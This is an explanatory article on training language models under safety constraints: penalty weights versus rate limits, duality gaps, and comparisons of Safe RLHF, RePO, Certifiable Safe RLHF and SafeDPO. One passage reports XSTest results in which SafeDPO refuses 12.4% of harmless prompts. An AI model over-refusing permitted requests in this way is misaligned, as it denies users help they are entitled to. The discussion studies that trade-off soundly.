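An overall limit of 1% on the violation rate requires a penalty weight of about $6.1\beta$. At that weight, nearly 99% of the remaining violations fall on the hard prompt. Using the limit instead of the weight leads to the same model, so the violations are just as concentrated. This concentration comes from averaging over prompts.

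If each prompt had a separate limit of 1%, the easy prompt would need a weight of $2.40\beta$ and the hard prompt $6.79\beta$, so no single penalty would match both limits exactly. A developer could use the larger weight everywhere, but this would push the easy prompt's violation rate far below its limit. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) note in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* that many methods limit only the average because a limit on every possible response is hard to enforce with a neural network.

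Because $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$ is positive for every finite weight $\lambda$, no finite penalty brings the violation rate to exactly zero. Once the rate is low, each further tenfold reduction requires raising the weight by about $2.3\beta$.

Only the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ matters, so a weight that worked in one training run can fail in the next. Suppose the developer doubles $\beta$ to keep the model closer to the reference policy and leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. If the violation rate on the easy prompt still starts at 10%, it now ends at about 1%, ten times the rate in the first run. A 0.1% limit on the violation rate would mean the same thing in both runs.

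### When every limit has a matching weight

In the idealised setting, the overall violation rate falls smoothly from its starting rate towards zero as $\lambda$ rises, so each limit in between has exactly one matching weight. A limit above the starting rate needs no penalty.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, establish this equivalence for any number of limits on average safety scores. For any set of weights, the highest value of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best score that a policy within the limits can achieve. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest such value over all weights and that best score. Huang and colleagues show that the gap is zero if some policy meets every limit with some margin. A limit of $\alpha = 0$ fails this condition because no policy can have a negative violation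 rate. This is consistent with the fact that no finite weight brings the rate to zero.

Huang and colleagues also warn that an arbitrary fixed weight will not generally solve the constrained problem. Their method finds the right weight before training the model. For a yes-or-no event, the function to minimise is, up to a constant,

$$D(\lambda) = \lambda\alpha + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\big(1 - p_0(x) + p_0(x)\,e^{-\lambda/\beta}\big)\Big]$$

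The dual function's slope at any weight $\lambda$ is $\alpha - V(\pi_\lambda)$, so the function reaches its minimum where the violation rate equals the limit. A developer can estimate the function from stored responses and their scores. Huang and colleagues illustrated this approach for a graded cost, using 128 responses that a version of Alpaca-7B generated for each of 1,000 prompts. After finding the weight, the developer trains once with an ordinary fixed penalty. The hardest prompts could make the estimate inaccurate, because a model that almost always breaks the rule on a prompt may not produce a single safe response in 128 attempts.

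Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the same equivalence holds for agents that act over many steps. Their proof relies on mixing policies. In the earlier example, a developer who sent 20% of requests to Eager and refused the rest would get a violation rate of 1% and an average helpfulness of 0.34. Changing the shares gives any point on the straight line between Eager and a model that refuses everything. If every such mixture is available, a graph of the best helpfulness at each violation rate never dips below a straight line joining two of its points, so weighted sums can find every point on it. For agents, Paternain and colleagues blend how often two policies visit each situation and take each action there, and show that a single policy can always produce the blended frequencies.

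A zero duality gap guarantees that the best scores agree, but training with the right weight can still return the wrong policy. Suppose Eager and Refuser are the only available models and the limit is 1%. The 20% mixture is then optimal, and the matching weight is 14. At that weight, Eager, Refuser and every mixture of them score 0.2, so training could return any of them. It returns Eager if the weight is slightly below 14 and Refuser if the weight is slightly above.

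*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a simple patrol task. An agent moves between three regions and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them, and as much time as possible in the remaining one. Choosing at random between the available moves solves the task, but training with fixed weights on the two required regions does not. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the remaining region, which leaves too little for the other two. If either weight is above 1, the agent stays in one required region forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so training does not favor the correct one. These constraints count yes-or-no events, so the example applies directly to rate limits.

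Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the problem disappears when only one policy maximises the Lagrangian. The KL term ensures this in the single-response setting. Liu and colleagues show that the term gives the objective a second derivative of $-\beta/\pi(y \mid x)$ with respect to the probability of each response. This is negative when $\beta$ is positive, so the objective curves downwards in every direction and only one policy maximises it. For language models, the match between weights and limits therefore depends on a positive $\beta$ as well as on free mixing.

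### When no weight works

Training can't set the probability of every response separately in a real network, because the same parameters control its behaviour on all prompts. Averaging the parameters of two networks also doesn't produce a mixture of their behaviour. The graph of achievable trade-offs can therefore have a dip, and no penalty weight makes the models in that dip optimal.

We can see how by replacing Careful with a model called Hesitant, which has a helpfulness of 0.3 and a violation rate of 1%. If the developer cannot mix models, a 1% ceiling selects Hesitant. No penalty weight selects it, because Hesitant outscores Eager only at weights above 15 and Refuser only at weights below 10.

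*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a version of this failure with a single adjustable number. Training picks $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimise the loss $\cos x$, subject to the limit $\sin x \le \epsilon$. Raising $x$ lowers the loss but brings $\sin x$ closer to the limit, so the solution is the largest $x$ allowed. For $\epsilon = 0.5$, that is about 0.52, where the loss is about 0.87.

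The penalty version minimises $\cos x + c\sin x$ for a fixed weight $c$. This curve bulges upwards for every weight, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. If $c$ is below 1, training goes to $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, far above the limit. If $c$ is above 1, it goes to $x = 0$, where $\sin x$ is 0 but the loss is at its highest. At $c = 1$ the two ends tie. The correct Lagrange multiplier for $\epsilon = 0.5$ is about 0.58, but with that as the fixed weight, the desired answer is the highest point of the penalised curve.

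Mixing the two ends of the range, choosing each half the time, would give an average $\sin x$ of 0.5 and an average loss of 0.5, well below 0.87. The penalty fails here because $x$ has to be a single number, just as a trained network has to be a single set of parameters.

Ramirez and colleagues solved the example at all eight limits they tried, using a multiplier that adjusts during training. The simplest form of this method also fails on this problem, because it oscillates or gets stuck at an end of the range. They had to damp the changes in the multiplier to make the method settle. Stating a constraint makes the right answer reachable in principle, but the developer still needs an algorithm that can find it.

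It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that the exact formula for the best policy holds at any fixed weight, but that the problem is no longer single-peaked once a network represents the policy. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains a language model to write database queries under constraints, attributes the difficulty to the transformer's non-linear layers. It also proves that the duality gap depends mainly on how closely the network can approximate the ideal policy, and is zero if the approximation is perfect.

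Paternain and colleagues reached a similar result for agents. If a network can match any policy to within an error of $\epsilon$, the loss from solving the penalised problem instead of the constrained one is at most proportional to $\epsilon$. The bound grows when the multipliers are large or when distant rewards are given more weight. They tested the result on a small grid where an agent could reach its goal by a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one. The agent was required to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. With a detailed representation of the grid, the loss was almost zero and the agent learned to use the safe bridge. With very coarse representations, the loss was large and the agent failed to learn the task.

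These results suggest that the gap should be small for a large language model with plenty of capacity. But $\epsilon$ is hard to measure for such a model, and the theorems concern the best possible parameters, which training may not find. For agents, the gap also depends on the type of limit. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is above zero even with unrestricted policies, because the limit has to hold in the worst case of an uncertain environment. The gap in that example disappears once the environment is known.

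### Finding the right weight in practice

Even when a matching weight exists, the developer has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small classification task. A linear model classified 400 points, and its average predicted probability for one of the two classes had to be at least 70%. This limit conflicted with accuracy because only half the points belonged to that class.

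None of the 20 penalty weights tested, from 0 to 100, came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or higher. When the same 20 numbers were used as step sizes, which set how quickly an adjustable multiplier moves, 15 reached the target. The other five were the smallest, and they moved the multiplier too slowly or, in the case of zero, not at all. Accuracy was about 84% for the step sizes that reached the target and 74% for the closest penalty weight, which met the limit.

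This is evidence that penalties are harder to tune, but not that no penalty would work. In the successful runs the multiplier settled at about 1.83, between the neighbouring grid weights of 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well find a suitable weight there. The target was also an average predicted probability, which changes smoothly with the model. A count of yes-or-no violations changes in jumps, so the task leaves out one of the main difficulties of training on a violation rate.

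In their other test, a finer search took seven full training runs. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most 50% of its connections. Penalty weights of 0.001 and 1 gave networks that used 84.5% and 25.3%. Five more runs, each with a weight between those of the closest results so far, brought the figure to 50.5%, which they accepted because it was within one percentage point of the limit. Earlier work had solved the same problem in a single run with an adjustable multiplier. The multiplier made each run less than 2% slower in this test and about 5% slower in the classification test.

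However, a poorly chosen penalty weight barely lowered the digit networks' accuracy on the training data. All seven reached at least 99.96%, including the one that used only a quarter of its connections. A developer who only wanted to meet the limit could have stopped after trying a weight of 1.

Neither test trains a language model, but Liu and colleagues provide a limited comparison using Llama-2-7B, with a ceiling of zero on a graded cost. A model trained with a weight of 1 had an average cost of −9.47 and an average reward of 2.90. With a weight of 0.4, the cost was −0.58 and the reward was 4.26. Both models met the ceiling, but the larger weight reduced the reward by about a third for safety that the ceiling didn't require. Two weights on one model can't show how common such losses are, but they suggest that the tuning problem isn't confined to small classifiers.

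### Can anyone check whether the model meets the requirement?

Ramirez and colleagues have another objection to fixed penalties, which would apply even if the right weight were easy to find. When a developer says that a model must break a rule in at most 0.1% of responses, other people can test that claim, report the result and argue about whether 0.1% is strict enough. If the developer later raises the limit to 0.5%, the change is visible. A developer who sets a penalty weight of 3 hasn't stated how often the model may break the rule. Lowering the weight to 2 also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that is supposed to produce no unsafe responses but ends up producing a few in exchange for a little more helpfulness, a trade that nobody explicitly approved.

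This is a strong argument for stating a limit, but a weaker one for putting it into the training objective. A developer can publish a limit of 0.1%, train with a penalty, and release the model only after tests show that it meets the limit. Outsiders could check that claim just as easily. A developer who trains with a constraint but keeps the limit secret is no more accountable than one who uses a penalty. Training with the constraint does help by adjusting the weight until the model meets the limit, whereas a developer using a penalty may be tempted to accept a near miss after several expensive runs.

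Ramirez and colleagues also answer the objections that fixed penalties are simple, fit standard training software, and often give acceptable results after moderate tuning. They reply that an adjustable multiplier also fits this software and adds only a few operations per constraint. They accept a tuned penalty when the developer needs only an acceptable trade-off, but not when the model has to meet a requirement.

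They concede more about the difficulty of training, since developers have to estimate violations from small batches of data and multipliers can oscillate or diverge. They answer that the penalised problem is just as noisy and irregular, and that its difficulty reappears when developers choose the weight. This is only partly convincing, because a fixed weight at least does not change during training. They also concede that a model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data, but reply that a penalty offers no better protection.

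Their criticism covers only weights that apply at every level of the constrained quantity. It does not cover classical penalty methods, which penalize only the amount by which a model exceeds its limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies its penalty only above a threshold, so it is closer to those methods than to a plain weighted sum.

Ramirez and colleagues accept most fully the objection that some goals have no natural limit. A developer may want a model to apologise less often or to avoid lecturing users, without believing that 3% of responses is acceptable and 4% is not. A limit would impose an arbitrary cutoff, and it would stop discouraging the behaviour once the rate fell below it. A penalty keeps discouraging every instance in proportion to its severity, so Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for such preferences and constraints for requirements the developer is unwilling to trade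 away.

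## Why can a model meet an average-cost limit and still break the rules often?

A limit on average cost doesn't restrict how many responses break a rule if very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Safe RLHF uses this kind of limit. Later methods try to prevent this offsetting by ignoring how safe the safe responses are, or by excluding unsafe responses.

### How Safe RLHF limits average cost

Dai and colleagues start by separating judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, which ordinary preference data combines. Crowdworkers label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation or financial crime. They then compare responses to the same prompt twice, once on each quality. In the earlier car example, they would rank the working instructions as more helpful and the polite refusal as more harmless. When asked separately, crowdworkers agreed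 with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels train a cost model. Suppose crowdworkers judge response 1 more harmful than response 2. The cost model's loss for that pair is

$$-\log\sigma(c_1 - c_2)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_1 c_1)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_2 c_2)$$

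Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two costs, and $s$ is 1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The comparison term pushes $c_1$ above $c_2$, and the label terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. In the first round of training, the sign of the cost matched the safety label on 95.6% of test responses. With a model trained on comparisons alone, it matched on only 55.4%, because comparisons determine the differences between costs but not where zero lies.

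Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. They considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

The offset $d$ makes the limit stricter. With $d = 3$, for example, the average cost has to be −3 or lower. Training also includes the usual KL penalty.

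A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the limit. At each step, training updates the model on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, divided by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't make the steps larger. It then updates the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \eta\,\lambda\,(\bar c + d)$$

where $\bar c$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\eta$ is a step size. If $\lambda = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $d = 0$, an average cost of 2 raises the multiplier to about 1.02, and an average cost of −5 lowers it to about 0.95. Updating the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive.

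Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new labels and fitting new reward and cost models each time. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses. The average-cost limit was zero in the first round and −3 in the others. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Elo scores based on their pairwise comparisons imply that the final model would beat Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

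So a model trained with an average limit can have a low violation rate. These results don't show how much the limit contributed, because each round also added new data and attack prompts. The adjustable multiplier did better than all seven fixed penalty weights, which supports adjusting the weight during training. But both approaches used the same signed cost, so the comparison doesn't test whether to measure average cost or count violations.

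### How safe responses offset unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* calls the main weakness of average limits "safety compensation". It gives the example of a model that answers two prompts, one at a cost of −10 and the other at +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half of its responses are unsafe.

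More generally, suppose every safe response costs $-a$ and every violation costs $b$. If the violation rate is $V$, the average cost is $bV - a(1-V)$. A limit of zero then allows any rate up to

$$V = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With $a = 10$ and $b = 5$, two thirds of the responses can be violations. With $a = 95$ and $b = 5$, the share rises to 95%. A stricter limit of −3 lowers these figures to about 47% and 92%. The model can therefore break the rules more often and still meet the limit if it lowers the cost model's scores for its safe responses.

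The multiplier makes this problem worse because it shrinks once the average cost falls below the limit, so training concentrates on helpfulness. The RePO paper tested this on a set of prompts where Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF did not improve safety any further. In the paper's experiments, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end of Safe RLHF training, compared with only a few of the 128 responses in each batch for a method that penalised only positive costs.

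Average cost can rank two models in the wrong order. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a Safe RLHF model with one trained by its own method, which excludes unsafe responses. The Safe RLHF model had a better average cost (−11.8 vs. −7.7) but more violations (8.75% vs. 4%). The cost model that scored the responses was very similar to the one used to train the Safe RLHF model, which probably helped lower its average. With other evaluators, Safe RLHF lost its advantage.

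### What an average can guarantee

An average limit does restrict the violation rate if costs can't be negative. Suppose a response counts as a violation when its cost is at least $\tau$, and the average cost is $\mu$. Each violation adds at least $\tau$ to the total, and no other response can subtract from it. The average must therefore be at least $\tau V$, which gives

$$V \le \frac{\mu}{\tau}$$

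By Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability, the violation rate is at most the average cost divided by the cut-off for a violation. If costs run from 0 to 1 and the cut-off is 0.5, an average of 0.05 guarantees a violation rate of at most 10%.

The guarantee is usually loose. In this example, the violation rate reaches 10% only if every violation has a cost of exactly 0.5 and every other response has a cost of zero. If every response has a cost of 0.05, the average is the same but there are no violations. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.1%, a developer would need to limit the average cost to 0.0005, which might require suppressing many acceptable responses that have small positive costs.

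A limit on the average of a signed cost guarantees nothing about the violation rate unless the developer knows how low the cost can go. If the cost can't fall below $-a$, then an average of $-m$ or lower guarantees a violation rate of at most $1 - m/a$. With $a = 10$ and a limit of −3, that maximum is 70%. With a limit of zero it is 100%, which is no guarantee. Dai and colleagues describe the offset $d$ as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but the same offset can allow very different probabilities depending on how spread out the costs are.

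### Penalising only positive costs

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) averages only the positive part of each response's cost, $\max(c,0)$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\max(c(x,y),0)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In the two-prompt example, the costs of −10 and +5 become 0 and 5. The average is now 2.5 instead of −2.5, so the penalty stays active.

In practice, RePO splits each training batch by the sign of the cost. It trains safe responses on reward alone and unsafe ones on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, again divided by $1+\lambda$. It then raises the weight in proportion to the batch's average positive cost:

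$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda + \eta\,\mathbb{E}[\max(c,0)],\;\lambda_{\max}\big)$$

This weight can never fall, because the average positive cost is never negative. The target is an average of exactly zero, and no model can go below it, so the results in the previous section that match limits with finite weights don't apply. RePO caps the weight at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B. If the weight reaches its cap, RePO becomes a fixed penalty on positive costs.

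They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, the stepwise method from Wachi and colleagues. The table shows their safety rates converted into violation rates.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Violations (cost model) | Violations (GPT-4o) | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% | −0.71 |
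| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 19.3% | 40.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Supervised only | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 46.3% | 75.1% | +2.90 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% | +0.16 |

On Alpaca-7B, RePO and Safe RLHF had similar average costs, but Safe RLHF had more than twice as many violations as scored by the cost model. On Llama3.2-3B, RePO had both a much lower average cost and fewer violations, so that comparison is less useful for distinguishing average cost from violation rate.

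The two violation columns use different prompts as well as different judges. The cost model scored responses to the test set that accompanies Safe RLHF's training data. GPT-4o scored responses to 100 of those prompts and to four other prompt sets, covering physical safety, hateful speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions. On those 100 prompts, GPT-4o flagged 6% of RePO's responses and 19% of Safe RLHF's for Alpaca-7B, and 14% and 27% for Llama3.2-3B. Most of RePO's jump from 3.9% to 28% therefore seems to come from the other four sets, whose prompts were harder or less familiar. About half of RePO's responses to the physical-safety prompts were unsafe.

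The RePO and Safe RLHF training runs differed in more than the positive part, although the RePO paper treats the comparison as a test of that part alone. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF baseline was a model that Dai and colleagues had already released, from the first of their three rounds. For Llama3.2-3B, the RePO researchers trained both models but used different learning rates. In RePO, they also scaled down the reward signal to a tenth of the cost signal on Alpaca-7B and a twentieth on Llama3.2-3B, and they list no such scaling for their Safe RLHF run. Some of RePO's gain may come from these settings.

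RePO's higher reward scores suggest that the extra safety didn't make the model less helpful. GPT-4o also rated RePO's responses better than Alpaca-7B's in 68% of comparisons and worse in only 8%, but its instructions were to prioritise harmlessness. None of these results measures over-refusal.

### Averaging before taking the positive part

The objective in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* looks similar to RePO's, but it applies the positive part after averaging:

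$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d,\;0\big)$$

Here $d$ is the limit itself. For costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, the penalty is $\max(-2.5, 0) = 0$, so this objective has the same weakness as Safe RLHF's. By Jensen's inequality, taking the positive part of each response's cost minus $d$ before averaging always gives a penalty at least as large.

The method's actual costs run from 0 to 1, because its cost model is a classifier that estimates whether a response is unsafe. This limits how much safe responses can offset unsafe ones. If a response counts as unsafe at 0.5 or above, the violation rate can be at most twice the average cost, by Markov's inequality. An average limit of 0.05 would therefore keep the rate at or below 10%, but a limit of 0.5 would allow every response to be a violation.

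The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about average cost. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ and the fixed weight is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy's average cost exceeds the limit by no more than $\epsilon$. Any larger excess would incur a penalty greater than $R_{\max}$, making the total score negative. A policy that meets the limit incurs no penalty, so it would score higher. This argument requires rewards of zero or more, but the theorem covers rewards as low as $-R_{\max}$. For rewards that low, the weight would have to be twice as large. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy, so it doesn't certify any particular trained model.

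In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreak prompts written to get around a model's safety training, the method beat Safe RLHF with win rates of 59.5% for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win. On 120 jailbreak prompts not used in training, 106 of the method's responses were safe according to its own cost model, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. Using that cost model probably favours the method. In a separate test on 1,000 prompts, experts confirmed 842 of the method's responses as safe and 714 of Safe RLHF's.

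These improvements can't be credited to the objective alone, because the researchers also replaced the cost model. They argued that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming keywords and that training it on pairwise comparisons can push the cost of safe responses above zero. Five responses to one prompt provide ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the pressure to give a safe response a higher cost than an even safer one can outweigh its label. The researchers did not separate the effects of the new cost model from those of the new objective, and left that to future work.

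With a fixed weight of 30, every response fell in the safe region, including the responses to jailbreak prompts, but many borderline-safe answers lost much of their helpfulness score. An average limit can therefore produce very few violations if the developer enforces it heavily enough.

When the model is in use, the method does apply the positive part to individual responses. The model writes several candidates, and the system picks the one with the highest $r - \lambda\max(c-d,0)$. With ten candidates, more than 90% of the selected responses were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. This rule can pick a safe response only if at least one candidate is safe.

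### Excluding unsafe responses altogether

SafeDPO, the method that Kim and colleagues developed, returns to the original requirement that every response be safe. In theory, it gives each unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. The best policy then has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is safe}\\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe}\end{cases}$$

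This is the limit of a fixed penalty on the yes-or-no event $v$ as its weight grows without bound. The size of the cost matters only in determining whether the response is unsafe.

Kim and colleagues also work out how large a finite penalty must be to keep the violation rate at or below $\epsilon$ on every prompt. Suppose rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and the reference policy gives a safe response with probability at least $\delta$ on every prompt. The penalty weight then needs to be at least

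$$\lambda = r_{\max} - r_{\min} + \beta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

If rewards run from 0 to 1, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a weight of about 1.91 keeps the violation rate at or below 0.1%. Safe RLHF's limit on average cost provides no comparable guarantee. However, the formula assumes a policy that can give each response any probability, which a trained network can't do exactly.

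To train the model, SafeDPO adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, comparing both with the reference policy. SafeDPO first edits the pairs. If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them. It discards the pair if both are unsafe. The loss for each remaining pair, with preferred response $y_w$ and other response $y_l$, is

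$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \Delta\right)$$

The margin $\Delta$ applies only when one response is safe and the other is unsafe, and it makes training separate them further. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the best policy. In practice, a very large margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

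On the standard test set, an independent cost model flagged 2.8% of SafeDPO's responses as violations, and GPT-4 flagged none. When Kim and colleagues removed every pair with an unsafe preferred response instead of swapping any, the violation rate was 49.5%.

Human annotators found a much smaller difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. They judged 5.7% of SafeDPO's responses unsafe, compared with 6.8% of Safe RLHF's, and found about half of each model's responses helpful. Each model gave only two responses to each of 100 prompts, so the safety difference amounts to about two responses. On this evidence, the stronger argument for SafeDPO is that it achieves similar results with simpler training.

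SafeDPO differed more clearly from Safe RLHF on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Many of the safe prompts look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game. SafeDPO gave no unsafe responses to the unsafe prompts, while Safe RLHF gave unsafe responses to 15.5% of them. But SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the safe prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF.

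Kim and colleagues attribute these refusals to the strict constraint. But their ideal policy, like the one in the previous section, leaves the relative probabilities of safe responses unchanged, so the extra refusals probably come from the network generalising from dangerous prompts to harmless ones that look similar.

### Frequency and severity

RePO prevents safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, but it doesn't measure the violation rate. Suppose one set of 100 responses has a single violation with a cost of 50, and another has ten violations with a cost of 1 each. The average positive cost is 0.5 for the first set and 0.1 for the second, so the second scores better under RePO even though it has ten times as many violations. The average would also be 0.1 if all 100 responses were violations with a cost of 0.1 each. By Markov's inequality, a limit on the average positive cost also limits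 how many responses can have a cost above any given positive level, but it doesn't limit the number of very mild violations.

The ten mild violations would be preferable if the severe one were as dangerous as the nerve gas recipe in the first section. A yes-or-no penalty can't produce this preference because it shrinks the weight of every violating response to a prompt by the same factor. Violations become rarer, but the mix of mild and severe ones stays the same. A graded penalty multiplies the weight of a response with cost $c$ by $e^{-\lambda c/\beta}$. If $\lambda/\beta = 0.1$, a violation with a cost of 1 keeps about 90% of its weight, while one with a cost of 50 keeps less than 1%.

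This advantage depends on the costs measuring severity, and Safe RLHF's costs do so only partly. Its cost model fits $\sigma(c)$ to the probability that people would judge a response more harmful than one on the border between safe and unsafe. A cost of 1 means a probability of about 73%, and a cost of 5 means about 99%. A high cost can mean that a response is clearly unsafe but not especially dangerous, so a cost of 50 doesn't mean fifty times as much harm as a cost of 1.

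Graded costs may still help training. When Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less. The classifier's output was also graded, so this doesn't show that costs work better than counts, but it suggests that information about which responses are worse can help. A developer who counts violations can keep some of this information by setting separate limits, such as 1% for rude remarks and 0.001% for weapons instructions.

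Conditional value at risk (CVaR) combines frequency and severity in one measure. It is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses, where the developer chooses $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ it equals the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the worst possible cost. The table shows the CVaR for the two sets of responses, assuming that each safe response has a cost of −10.

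| Measure | One violation of cost 50 | Ten violations of cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 1% | 10% |
| Average cost | −9.4 | −8.9 |
| Average positive cost (RePO) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −4 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 50 | 1 |

The set with one severe violation looks better when CVaR covers the worst 10% of responses, because that 10% still includes nine safe responses that offset the violation. It looks worse when CVaR covers the worst 5% or 1%. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore affects how heavily rare, severe violations count.

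Unlike an ordinary average, CVaR can guarantee a violation rate even with signed costs. If the CVaR of the worst 1% of responses is zero or less, at most 1% of responses can be violations. If more than 1% were violations, every response in the worst 1% would have a positive cost, and so would their average. A CVaR limit of zero is also stricter than the corresponding rate limit. For example, the set with ten mild violations meets a 10% rate limit, but its CVaR at that level is 1.

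CVaR also has a close mathematical connection to RePO:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c) = \min_t\left\{t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(c-t,0)]\right\}$$

Setting $t = 0$ gives RePO's average positive cost divided by $\alpha$, which can't be lower than the true CVaR. If RePO reduced the average positive cost to its target of zero, CVaR would be zero or less at every level.

Dai and colleagues trace their original per-response constraint to *Risk-constrained reinforcement learning with percentile risk criteria*, a 2017 paper by Chow and others on limiting CVaR and the probability of high costs. Safe RLHF limits only the average cost, which is much easier to estimate during training. A batch of 128 responses, the size used in the RePO experiments, contains on average about 1.3 responses from the worst 1%, so each update under a CVaR limit at that level would depend on one or two costs.

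## How can training lower a count of yes-or-no events?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which works out how a small change in each parameter would change a score, then moves the parameters in the direction that improves it. A small change in the parameters often leaves a count of violations exactly where it was, so a count seems poorly suited to this method. The developer can still use the count as it is if the model writes new responses during training, but has to replace it with a smooth substitute if training relies on a fixed set of stored answers.

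### When the model writes its own responses

The violation rate on a prompt is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times $v$. The model's parameters $\theta$ affect the probabilities, but they don't affect the judge's verdict on a given response. The gradient for one prompt is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,v(x,y) = \sum_y v(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[v(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

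The last step uses the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Averaging over prompts gives the gradient of $V$. Training can estimate this gradient by sampling responses and getting a verdict on each, then lower the log-probability of those that break the rule. This doesn't require differentiating the judge, so the judge can be a person or a program.

A model with one parameter, $\theta$, makes this easy to check. Suppose it breaks the rule with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which changes smoothly with $\theta$ even though each verdict is a yes or a no. The gradient of $\log p$ is $1-p$, so the formula gives $p(1-p)$, which is the exact slope of $p$. At a violation rate of 20%, the slope is 0.16.

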